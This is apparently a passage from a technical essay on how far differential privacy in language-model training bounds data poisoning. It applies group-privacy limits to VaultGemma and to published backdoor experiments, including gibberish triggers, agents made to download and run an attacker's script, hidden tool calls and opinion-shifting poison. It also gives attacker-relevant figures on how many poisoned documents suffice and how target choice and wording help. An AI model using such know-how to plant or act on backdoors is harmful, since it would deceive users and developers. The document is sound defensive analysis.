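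For Gaussian noise the curve has a simple form. Suppose a procedure publishes a number plus Gaussian noise, and one record can shift the number by μ standard deviations of the noise. The observer's best test is to check whether the published number exceeds a threshold. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If the test gives a false alarm with probability p, it detects the change with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ). Dong and colleagues call a procedure μ-Gaussian differentially private if nobody can detect a single changed record more reliably than this.

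Group privacy then takes one line. Each altered example moves the position Φ⁻¹(p) by at most μ, so k of them move it by at most kμ, and

p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ).

Dong and colleagues prove this for every procedure that satisfies the μ-guarantee. They also prove a general version that applies any trade-off curve k times in succession, and show that it cannot be improved without knowing more about the procedure. For a single (ε, δ) pair, the general version is the rule of taking the lower of two limits at each step.

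The exponential growth disappears because a shift of fixed size multiplies a probability by less as that probability rises. With μ = 0.101, one example can multiply a probability of one in a million by 1.64, one of 1% by 1.30, and one of 10% by 1.19. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a formula for the μ at which the Gaussian curve and the ε line allow the same p′ for a given p. For ε = 0.5, this μ is about 0.10 when p is one in a million and about 0.31 when p is 10%. So by the time the behaviour appears in a tenth of replies, the chain in effect gives each new example three times the influence of the first.

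The value μ = 0.101 was chosen to match the table. By the exact conversion that Dong and colleagues give, a procedure with this μ satisfies ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁸. For one poisoned example and a baseline of one in a million, the two descriptions give almost the same limit, 1.64 and 1.66 in a million. They separate as k grows:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Simple formula | Lower of two limits at each step | Gaussian curve |
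|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.009% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.32% |
| 28 | vacuous | 80% | 2.8% |
| 36 | vacuous | 99.6% | 13.5% |
| 47 | vacuous | 99.998% | 50% |

Readers can use the last column only if they know that the whole curve is Gaussian. If a developer publishes only "ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁸", they have to use the middle columns. The Gaussian limit also becomes too weak to be useful as the group grows. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline, 3 as basically not private and 6 as giving almost no guarantee. With μ = 0.101 per example, a group of ten is at the borderline and a group of sixty has practically no protection.

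### Estimating μ for DP-SGD

DP-SGD releases thousands of sums with Gaussian noise added, each computed from a random batch that usually leaves out the poisoned example. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a given noisy sum is on poisoned data than on clean data) therefore stays close to 1 at most steps.

Let q be the probability that an example enters a batch, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. In the worst case, the poisoned example always has a gradient of the full clipped length, in a direction that nothing else affects. On clean data, the noisy sum in that direction follows a bell curve centred at 0. On poisoned data, it follows the same curve with probability 1 − q, and with probability q a curve shifted by the clipping length. On clean data, the likelihood ratio at one step averages 1, and its variance is q² · (exp(1/σ²) − 1), a quantity that also appears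 in the proof by Abadi and colleagues. Multiplying the ratios of T steps adds their logarithms, and a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. The result looks like a single Gaussian release with

μ ≈ q · √(T · (exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula is an approximation that becomes exact as T grows and q shrinks, with q√T approaching a constant. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) recommends this kind of approximation for neural networks because their training takes tens of thousands of steps, and reports that it is very accurate in the settings it tests. Dong and colleagues derive a different formula for fixed-size batches with replace-one neighbours, so the formula used has to match how the code draws batches.

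In the example from Abadi and colleagues, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the Gaussian estimate gives μ ≈ 0.254. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this converts to ε ≈ 0.94, compared with the ε ≈ 1.26 their accountant proved. For a baseline of one in a million and ten poisoned examples, chaining the ε = 1.26 guarantee gives no useful limit, because the δ term alone exceeds 1. The Gaussian estimate of the limit is 1.3% at ten examples and first passes one half at 19.

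If σ is large, exp(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the estimate simplifies to q√T/σ, which is what T plain Gaussian releases with noise σ/q would give. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that random batches behave this way in the limit of many steps. The simplified formula is unsafe when σ is small. The two versions differ by less than 2% at σ = 4, but the fuller formula is 1.31 times as large at σ = 1 and 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, a single batch that contains the poisoned example can reveal a great deal, and the simplified formula misses this because it averages over batches.

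Neither version is a proof for a training run of finite length, and the error matters most for rare behaviours. Approximations by a normal distribution are good near the middle and poor in the far tail, where a baseline of one in a million lies. Dong and colleagues also prove a version with an explicit error term γ, for batches of fixed size:

p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p + γ) + μ̃) + γ,

where μ̃ is a slightly different estimate of μ. Their formula makes γ at least 0.56/√T, which is 0.56% for a run of 10,000 steps. For one altered example and a baseline of one in a million, the proven limit is therefore above 1.1%, while the approximation for the run above gives about 3.4 in a million. For a behaviour that appears in 20% of clean replies, an error of this size hardly matters. For a backdoor it is larger than the entire baseline, so a defender who wants a proof has to calculate the curve without the normal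 approximation.

### Counting group members in each batch

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) derives the guarantee for a whole group directly, not from the guarantee for one example. Suppose the attacker adds k examples and each enters a batch independently with probability q. The number in a batch then follows a binomial distribution. If i of them are present, their clipped gradients can shift the sum by at most i clipping lengths, and they reach that maximum only if they all point the same way. The worst case for one step is therefore found by comparing a bell curve centred at 0 with a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k, weighted by the binomial probabilities. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) had suggested this treatment of groups, and Ganesh wrote out the proof and the software procedure.

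The clean examples in a batch have the same distribution whether or not the data is poisoned, so Ganesh fixes them, shows that the comparison holds for every possible set of clean examples, and concludes that it holds for the average over all such sets. The gradients at each step depend on the parameters produced by earlier steps, but the steps can still be combined as if they were separate because the comparison holds for all possible parameters. Combining T copies of the one-step comparison numerically then gives, for any ε, the δ that holds for the whole group.

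With q = 0.01 and nine poisoned examples, about 91% of batches contain none of them, 8.3% contain one and 0.3% contain two or more. Over 2,000 steps, that is roughly 166 batches with one and seven with two or more. The old method multiplies the guarantee for a single example without using these numbers.

Ganesh compared the two methods in a common test setting for image classifiers, with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶ for the group. Under the old conversion, ε grew exponentially with k. Reaching that group δ requires a far smaller δ for a single example, and at σ = 1 this number became too small for the software to handle, so a widely used Google library returned ε = ∞ from nine examples on. Under the new analysis, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even where ε had reached about 50.

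Growth in proportion is much better than exponential growth, but the limit on a behaviour still contains exp(ε). At ε = 50 that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which excludes nothing of practical interest. The more useful gain is that δ no longer has to grow with the group, and that the software can calculate a δ for every ε. Write δₖ(ε) for this value. The text bound then holds for every ε at once, and a defender can use the lowest:

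p′ ≤ exp(ε) · p + δₖ(ε), for whichever ε makes the right-hand side smallest.

For a true Gaussian curve, this minimum is exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ). For DP-SGD, it is a proven limit, apart from rounding in the numerical calculation, and it includes the tail effects that the Gaussian estimate leaves out.

Ganesh's analysis is also tight, meaning that some training problem reaches the limit exactly. In his example there is one parameter, the clean examples have no gradient, and the k group members always push in the same direction with full force. Real poisoned examples may not be able to align so perfectly, so an attacker on a real model may have less influence than the analysis allows. The analysis also assumes that the observer sees the parameters after every step, while users of a language model see only text from the final model. Hiding the intermediate parameters can help a great deal in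 special cases such as linear losses, where *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* reports a fall in ε from 0.806 to 0.291 in one example. Neural networks do not have linear losses, though, and for general non-convex losses the same paper states that the step-by-step accounting is already tight even if the developer releases only the final parameters. Ganesh likewise conjectures that the improvement for such losses is marginal or zero.

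Batches of a fixed size need a separate calculation. A poisoned example that enters such a batch replaces a clean one, whose gradient may have pointed the opposite way, so each member of the group can shift the gradient sum by twice the clipping norm instead of once. Ganesh had to double the noise to get nearly the same ε for a group.

Edited pages also need their own analysis, since they involve both removals and additions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) handles any mixture of the two by comparing two distributions, one shifted by the added examples and the other shifted in the opposite direction by the removed examples. It also finds an error in an earlier group analysis of DP-SGD, which did not account for the larger shift when several altered examples fall into the same batch.

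## Behaviours that are almost absent before poisoning

Backdoors usually plant something that a clean model practically never does, such as answering a question with random tokens. One objection to using differential privacy against them is that the guarantee limits only how many times more likely a behaviour becomes, which barely constrains a behaviour that starts near zero. Such a behaviour can become a thousand times more likely without breaking the limit.

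Both premises of this argument are true. A thousandfold rise takes only 14 poisoned examples at ε = 0.5. And an attacker does not care about ratios. They need an attack success rate high enough to use, on triggered prompts only. But the conclusion does not follow, because a thousandfold rise from one in a billion is one in a million, and an attacker who cares about absolute rates has gained almost nothing. The same factor applied to a smaller baseline gives a smaller result. Under pure differential privacy, the limit on p′ is exp(kε) · p:

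| Clean baseline (p) | kε = 5 | kε = 10 | kε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.148 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00015 | 0.022 | vacuous |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00049 |

At kε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing for a behaviour that clean models show once in a thousand replies, but a behaviour they show once in a trillion replies can rise to at most about two in a hundred million. The guarantee therefore protects best against the rarest behaviour in the table. Even at kε = 20, where poisoning can multiply a behaviour's probability by up to 485 million, that behaviour can appear in at most about one reply in 2,000.

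Whether a rate of one in 2,000 is enough depends on the attack. If the trigger sits in a document that one victim will paste into a chatbot once, the attacker needs a rate close to 1. An attacker who types the trigger themselves, for example to make the model drop its refusals, can keep trying. If every trained model has the same rate, they succeed after about 2,000 attempts on average, which a script can make overnight. An attacker who accepts a rate of one in 2,000 instead of one half also lowers the minimum number of poisoned examples they need, by about 14 at ε = 0.5.

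### How little rarity costs the attacker

The protection is limited, because the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. At ε = 0.5, an attacker needs at least 27 poisoned examples to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to one half, and at least 54 for a one-in-a-trillion behaviour.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to tell users to send money to a particular cryptocurrency wallet, whose address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. A clean model that guessed each digit at random would write that address with probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Yet raising that probability to one half takes a minimum of 221 poisoned examples at ε = 0.5 and 56 at ε = 2, both fewer than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Each further digit makes the address 16 times less likely and adds between five and six examples to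 the minimum at ε = 0.5.

The attacker also chooses the target. A random ten-letter web domain would serve many of the same purposes as the wallet address. A clean model guessing letters would write that domain about once in 10¹⁴ tries, so the minimum falls from 221 to 64. The relevant p for a defender is therefore the rate at which a clean model produces the most common behaviour that would still satisfy the attacker.

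Under the Gaussian trade-off curve, a behaviour's rarity gives even less protection against poisoning. Each altered example shifts Φ⁻¹(p) by at most μ, and Φ⁻¹(p) moves away from zero slowly as p falls. It is −4.75 at one in a million and −7.03 at one in a trillion. For very small p, its distance from zero grows roughly as the square root of 2 · ln(1/p). With the earlier value of μ = 0.101, the attacker needs about 47 examples to raise the probability from one in a million to one half, about 70 from one in a trillion, and only about 101 from 10⁻²⁴.

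The first poisoned example can multiply the probability of a behaviour by more when the behaviour was rarer to begin with. At μ = 0.101, the factor is up to 1.64 for a baseline probability p of one in a million, 2.05 for one in a trillion and 2.8 for 10⁻²⁴. It grows without limit as p falls, which is why Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes.

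The kind of noise DP-SGD uses allows poisoning to multiply the rate of a behaviour by a larger factor when the behaviour is rarer. However, the highest rate permitted after poisoning still falls as the baseline falls. At μ = 0.101, ten poisoned examples can raise a baseline rate of one in a million to at most about 9 in 100,000, and a baseline rate of one in a trillion to at most 8.5 in ten billion.

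### The part of the limit that does not depend on p

Approximate differential privacy adds a term, δ, that does not depend on the clean baseline. A procedure that publishes its entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε equal to zero, because adding a record can change the output only when it publishes. If an attacker adds a record containing a sentence that occurs nowhere else in the data, the probability that the sentence appears in the output rises from zero to δ. Multiplying the baseline of zero by exp(ε) still gives zero, so the whole rise comes from the δ term.

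More copies of the sentence do not help the attacker here, because the procedure publishes everything or nothing. If it instead published a few randomly chosen records, inserting k poisoned records rather than one would make it about k times as likely that at least one is published.

The general limit permits much faster growth, and under some procedures the probability does grow that fast. Suppose a procedure counts the copies of a sentence in its data and publishes the sentence with a probability that depends on the count. The probability is zero with no copies and δ with one. For each further copy, the procedure multiplies the previous probability by exp(ε) and adds δ. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸, two copies give a probability of 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ and three give 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, but 34 copies give 37% and 35 give 61%. Every step satisfies the guarantee.

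The group formula shows where rarity stops helping. Write c for δ / (exp(ε) − 1). The limit for k altered examples is then the same as

p′ ≤ exp(kε) · (p + c) − c.

The attacker in effect starts from p + c, even when p is zero. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸, c is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. δ has little effect on the limit for behaviours much more common than that. For much rarer behaviours, the limit barely depends on p, so it is nearly the same for a one-in-a-trillion behaviour as for one that clean training cannot produce at all. The table below gives the number of poisoned examples at which each limit first allows the behaviour in half of replies. The Gaussian figures are rounded.

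| Clean baseline (p) | Pure, ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁸ | Gaussian curve, μ = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 27 | 27 | 47 |
| 10⁻¹² | 54 | 35 | 70 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 110 | 35 | 101 |
| 0 | never | 35 | never |

The last two columns can describe the same procedure, so the floor at 35 examples comes from the summary rather than the procedure. Canonne, in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (2021), says that the catastrophic failures the definition permits do not really happen with the algorithms in use. Mironov, in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017), points out that a single (ε, δ) pair for Gaussian noise allows a total failure that the noise itself may rule out.

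Rényi differential privacy, the variant that PMixED uses to add up its losses, has no such floor. It measures the privacy loss at a chosen order α above 1, and if the loss at that order is at most ε, Mironov's limit on a bad outcome is

p′ ≤ (exp(ε) · p)^((α − 1)/α).

If p is zero, so is p′. For Gaussian noise with a total shift of s standard deviations, the loss at order α is αs²/2. Ten poisoned examples at μ = 0.101 give s = 1.01. For a baseline of one in a trillion, the lowest Rényi limit is then about 1.1 in a billion, at an order of about 7.4. Computing the limit directly from the Gaussian curve gives 0.85 in a billion. The pair ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸ gives 2.3 in a million, about two thousand times the Rényi limit.

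Developers who publish only (ε, δ) pairs can get most of the benefit of the Rényi limit by publishing a second pair. The same Gaussian procedure also satisfies ε = 0.7 with δ of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Although its ε is larger, this pair gives a limit of about 1.1 in a billion for ten poisoned examples and a baseline of one in a trillion, which is as good as the Rényi limit. By convention, developers quote the smallest ε at a δ near one over the number of records, which suits privacy for individuals, but a larger ε with a far smaller δ is often more informative for rare planted behaviours.

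DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate at every step, so in principle clean training can end at any setting of the parameters. But the probability that clean training produces the attacker's model may be too small to measure, and the argument then depends again on the logarithm of that probability.

### When privacy implies robustness

An estimator is robust if it stays accurate after an adversary corrupts part of its data. Statisticians usually want this to hold when the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the records, such as 1%, however large the dataset is. A defender of a language model would want the same guarantee if 1% of a web corpus could be poisoned.

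Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, prove a version of the group privacy limit for this setting, which they call folklore and trace to work by Dwork and Lei in 2009. If a purely private estimator's error exceeds some tolerance with probability β on clean data, then after an adversary corrupts ln(1/γ)/ε records, it does so with probability at most β/γ. At ε = 0.5 and β = 10⁻⁹, for example, corrupting 32 records can raise this probability to at most 1%. This number does not depend on the size of the dataset, so it is a tiny fraction of a large one. Asi and colleagues note that work on private estimators mostly concerns settings where the guarantee does not cover corruption of a constant fraction of the records.

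Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, ask when it does. They prove that after corruption of a fraction η of n records, an (ε, δ)-private procedure leaves its set of good outputs with probability at most

exp(εηn) · (β + ηnδ).

In a dataset of a million records with 0.1% corrupted, the number of corrupted records, ηn, is 1,000. At ε = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 10²¹⁷. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% after poisoning, both β, the failure rate before poisoning, and the accumulated δ must be below about 10⁻²¹⁹. More generally, tolerating a constant fraction of corrupted records requires both β and δ to shrink exponentially with n. Georgiev and Hopkins note that δ is conventionally only polynomially small, such as one over a power of n.

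Simple estimators can achieve such a β. Suppose a million numbers lie between 0 and 1, and we publish their sum plus Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The published average is off by more than 0.01 only if the noise exceeds 10,000 in magnitude, which has probability exp(−5,000). By the group privacy limit, an attacker must alter about 10,000 records before an error this large can become likely. This matches common sense, because changing 10,000 numbers from 0 to 1 shifts the true average by 0.01. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but that does not weaken the protection here, because ln(1/β) is itself proportional to the size of the dataset.

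More elaborate private estimators differ in how the amount of data they need depends on their failure rate β. Georgiev and Hopkins compare algorithms for estimating a long vector of averages of which only s are not zero. The number of samples one algorithm needs includes the term s² + ln(1/β). With plenty of data, that algorithm can make β exponentially small, so it is automatically robust. For a much faster algorithm, the term is s² · ln(1/β), and extra data lowers its failure rate too slowly for the theorem to guarantee useful robustness.

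The usual way to make a private procedure fail less often is to run it many times and combine the results, but the privacy losses of the runs add up.

Limits on computation can sometimes keep a private learner from reaching the smallest failure rate that its data allows. Georgiev and Hopkins give the example of learning a parity function, which reports whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are set. A private learner with the smallest possible failure rate would automatically tolerate some false labels, and learning parities from falsely labelled examples is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can therefore achieve that failure rate unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong.

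### Do the conditions hold for language models?

Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem covers any procedure and any set of good outputs, including a language model and the set of replies without the planted behaviour. It is useful only if β, which here is the clean baseline p, is small enough. For Souly and colleagues' 250 documents at ε = 0.5, a pure guarantee rules out nothing unless p is below about 10⁻⁵⁴. Even the 40-digit wallet address has too high a baseline, at 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Under the Gaussian curve with μ = 0.101, p has to be below about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for the limit to stay under one half.

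More training data does not push a behaviour's baseline probability, p, towards zero as it does the probability of a large error in an average. A language model samples its reply from a distribution that gives every possible token some probability. How often a clean model switches to German or names a certain shop after a strange string depends on how it generalises to prompts it has never seen, and another billion ordinary web pages may not change that rate. For any broad behaviour with a baseline between one in a thousand and one in a trillion, ln(1/p) lies between about 7 and 28, however large the corpus.

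The defender's best case is a model that always writes its most probable token. The randomness then comes only from training, and p is the share of clean training runs that produce a backdoored model. If the noise would have to push the parameters a long way in a precise direction to create the backdoor, that share could be as small as an estimator's failure rate. There is a formula for how far the noise must push the average of a million numbers, but no comparable formula for a neural network. Georgiev and Hopkins work out the condition for estimators that solve much simpler problems, such as finding a mean.

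The δ condition fails more clearly. VaultGemma's published δ is roughly one over the number of its training sequences. Privacy accounting for the same model could give a much smaller δ at a larger ε, but with hundreds of poisoned examples, increasing ε multiplies p by a larger factor.

Asi and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction by building a private algorithm from any robust one. The private algorithm chooses each possible answer with a probability that falls by a factor of exp(ε/2) for every record someone would have to change to make the robust algorithm give that answer. An answer 1,000 changes away gets exp(−500ε) times the weight of the answer that needs no changes, so this design makes outputs that are hard to reach by poisoning rare on clean data too.

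The construction is infeasible for language models. It preserves accuracy but not computational efficiency, and the number of corrupted records that the original algorithm must tolerate grows with the number of parameters. For a billion parameters at ε = 0.5, with an allowed error one hundredth of the largest possible parameter length, the formula requires the algorithm to tolerate about 18 billion corrupted records, which is more than the roughly 13 billion records in VaultGemma's whole training set.

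### When the objection is right

Let r be the lowest attack success rate that the attacker can use. The objection is right if the attacker can plant at least

k = ln((r + c)/(p + c)) / ε

examples, where c is δ / (exp(ε) − 1) and is zero under pure differential privacy. From that point the guarantee no longer excludes the attack. Below it the objection is false, however close to zero the behaviour starts, and a smaller p never makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose that r is 1%, p is one in a billion, ε is 0.5 and δ is 10⁻⁸. With 26 poisoned examples the attack cannot succeed at that rate, and with 27 the published pair allows it. A defender who knows that the whole curve is Gaussian with μ = 0.101 can exclude it up to 36. Against an attacker with several hundred documents, the guarantee excludes almost no behaviour worth planting. That is because kε is large, and it would be equally true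 of a behaviour that clean models show once in a hundred replies.

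## How many poisoned examples a real guarantee tolerates

Experiments show roughly how many poisoned examples attackers have needed. Google published enough detail about VaultGemma to work out how many its guarantee covers.

### How many poisoned documents attackers have needed

The best-known figure is 250 documents, from a study in which Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, all with the backdoor that turns replies into gibberish. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each normally trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every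 combination with three random seeds.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, perplexity never rose sharply. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their percentage of the training text, predicted whether the attack succeeded. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity starts to climb once a model has seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text is mixed in.

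Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary harmless examples and equal numbers of two kinds of harmful question: those with the trigger, paired with an answer, and those without it, paired with a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

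Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic warned that more complex behaviours might follow different rules, and later work suggests that they do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in an ordinary request, and another was a string of ten rare punctuation marks.

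With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in any setting tested. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single replies. These figures come from one training run and are noisy, since the attack did slightly worse in a run with 50,000 documents. The attack worked well only when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents. At that level, the file-path trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of single replies.

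The wording of the documents mattered as much as their number. Those results came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note that a certain path should trigger a certain command. When Hu and colleagues instead wrote imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. An attack with 250 documents may therefore fail only because the documents are badly written. Published figures show how many documents were enough for the methods people have tried, and a better method could need fewer.

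The number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack varies widely across fine-tuning experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when 750 examples would have made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model fixed. Attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters began to succeed at counts as low as 3 to 15 poisoned examples, and attacks on a smaller model needed more examples.

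Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a small set of poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor alone but planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They explain this with a toy model in which the clean examples show which feature of the poisoned ones is the trigger. In the privacy bound, k includes any clean examples the attacker has to add, but not those the developer supplies.

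Some attackers only want to shift a model's opinion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests poison that is placed in public web discussions and favours one of two competing entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. Poison amounting to 0.1% of the tokens raised this to 73.9%, and 0.001% raised it to 58.3%. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% at 1.3 billion. In the agent experiments, by contrast, larger models kept more of the backdoor.

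### How many poisoned sequences VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. With k poisoned sequences, the simple group formula limits the probability of a behaviour to exp(2k) times its probability in clean models, plus a δ term. If clean models show the behaviour once in a million replies, the limit is 16% at six poisoned sequences. At seven it exceeds 100%, so the formula rules nothing out. Also applying the guarantee to the probability that the behaviour does not appear lowers the limit at seven sequences to 89%, but the limit is 98% at eight.

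The guarantee is not much stronger for a behaviour that clean training can never produce, because of the δ term. That term is about 0.008 at ten poisoned sequences, 0.46 at twelve, and more than 1 at thirteen. The published ε and δ therefore guarantee nothing about any behaviour, however rare, against an attacker who controls thirteen sequences.

The published settings also allow a rough estimate of the full trade-off curve, which is less pessimistic. The data held about 12.7 billion sequences and the expected batch was 517,989, so each sequence entered a given batch with probability q of about one in 24,500. Over 100,000 steps, q√T is 0.0129. At a noise multiplier of 0.614, the factor √(exp(1/σ²) − 1) is 3.63. The Gaussian estimate for DP-SGD is the product, μ ≈ 0.047 per sequence. For a clean baseline of one in a million, the two methods give these limits:

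| Poisoned sequences (k) | Published pair, simple formula | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| 6 | 16% | 3.9 in a million |
| 13 | vacuous | 17 in a million |
| 50 | vacuous | 0.8% |
| 100 | vacuous | 47% |
| 250 | vacuous | above 99.99% |

If the estimate is right, VaultGemma's training limits how far 50 poisoned sequences can raise the rate of a behaviour that would otherwise appear in one in a million replies, to about 1% of replies. The limit passes 50% at 102 poisoned sequences and is useless at 250.

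The estimate isn't a proof, and its normal approximation is too optimistic about very rare events. At the published δ, μ = 0.047 corresponds to an ε of about 0.26, while Google's accountant gives 2.0. Most of the gap comes from single steps with unusually large noise, which the approximation smooths away. A sequence takes part in about four batches, and in each there is a chance of about 3 in 100 billion that the noise along the sequence's gradient exceeds 6.5 standard deviations. One such step can raise the privacy loss to 2 on its own. The chance that this happens during training is about 1.3 in ten billion, close to the published δ. Allowing for these steps raises the limit for one poisoned sequence from 1.3 to nearly 2 in a million. They matter much less at 50 sequences, where a finer approximation gives about 1% instead of the table's 0.8%.

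*VaultGemma* gives a guarantee only for single sequences, so a defender who wants a proof covering several poisoned examples would have to run a numerical group analysis like Ganesh's on the real settings. Published comparisons suggest that analysing the group directly would give a tighter bound than extending the one-record guarantee. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) compares the two methods for groups of 16 records, with a noise multiplier of 5, a sampling probability of one in a thousand, and a target of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Extending the one-record guarantee allows fewer than 100 training steps, while the direct analysis allows more than 1,000. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) does the direct analysis with Rényi differential privacy, which reduces the noise needed by a factor that grows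 roughly as the group size to the power 0.58.

Opinions that are already common are harder to protect than rare behaviours. By the same Gaussian estimate, the bound permits the propaganda experiment's shift from 55.3% to 73.9% with only eleven poisoned sequences. The experiment used far more than eleven, so the bound would have to be much tighter to exclude the attack.

Pure differential privacy guarantees that 250 poisoned examples cannot raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million to above 1% if exp(250ε) ≤ 10,000. This requires ε ≤ 0.037, about one fifty-fourth of VaultGemma's value. If the defender can accept a probability of up to one half, ε can rise only to 0.052. The Gaussian curve requires a smaller reduction for the 1% limit, with μ ≤ 0.0097, about a fifth of VaultGemma's estimated μ.

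### What counts as one example

These figures are for poisoned sequences, but the experiments measured poisoning in documents. VaultGemma's training pipeline cuts and packs documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long document may take up several sequences and several short ones may share one. A document of 1,680 tokens that starts at a random point in a sequence touches 2.6 sequences on average. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would therefore touch about 660 sequences, and even 100 documents, which were too few to plant the backdoor, would touch about 260. On the Gaussian estimate, VaultGemma's guarantee keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour below 1% against about 20 such documents. The published (ε, δ) pair alone keeps it below 1% against only one document, because its limit is 0.3% at four sequences and 2.2% at five.

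Repetition lowers the number of poisoned documents the guarantee tolerates. Google's team gave higher weight to better sources, so a document can appear in the training mixture up to seven times. *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate records. If an attacker placed one 1,680-token document in the most heavily weighted source, its copies could touch about 18 sequences, and the published privacy parameters stop limiting the change in the model's output at thirteen. For most sources, a document appears fewer than three times.

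The comparison dataset also depends on how documents are packed into sequences. If the pipeline fills sequences in order, inserting one document may shift the boundaries of many later sequences, and all of them would count as changed. VaultGemma's zero-out convention avoids this by comparing the packed data with a copy in which the affected sequences are blank. The clean baseline is then a model trained without the poisoned text or any innocent text packed beside it. An edit counts as two changes per sequence, as it does under the add-or-remove convention.

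A developer could instead make the document the privacy unit by clipping the combined gradient of all its pieces and copies. Then 250 documents would count as 250 records, however long they are. Anthropic points out in another context that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data can make the page longer. Doing so would add records if the unit were the sequence, but not if it were the document.

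The unit can also be a user, as is common when the aim is to protect people's privacy. In *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, Ochs and Habernal (2024) criticise earlier work on private text generation for treating every text as a separate record, even though some people had written several. In a set of Amazon book reviews that one study used, at least 54 users had written more than one review. Ochs and Habernal suspect that the real protection was much weaker than reported. Group privacy fixes this in principle, but they doubted whether it was compatible with DP-SGD, because the proof they knew for random batches covered only single records. Ganesh had published a proof for groups some months earlier.

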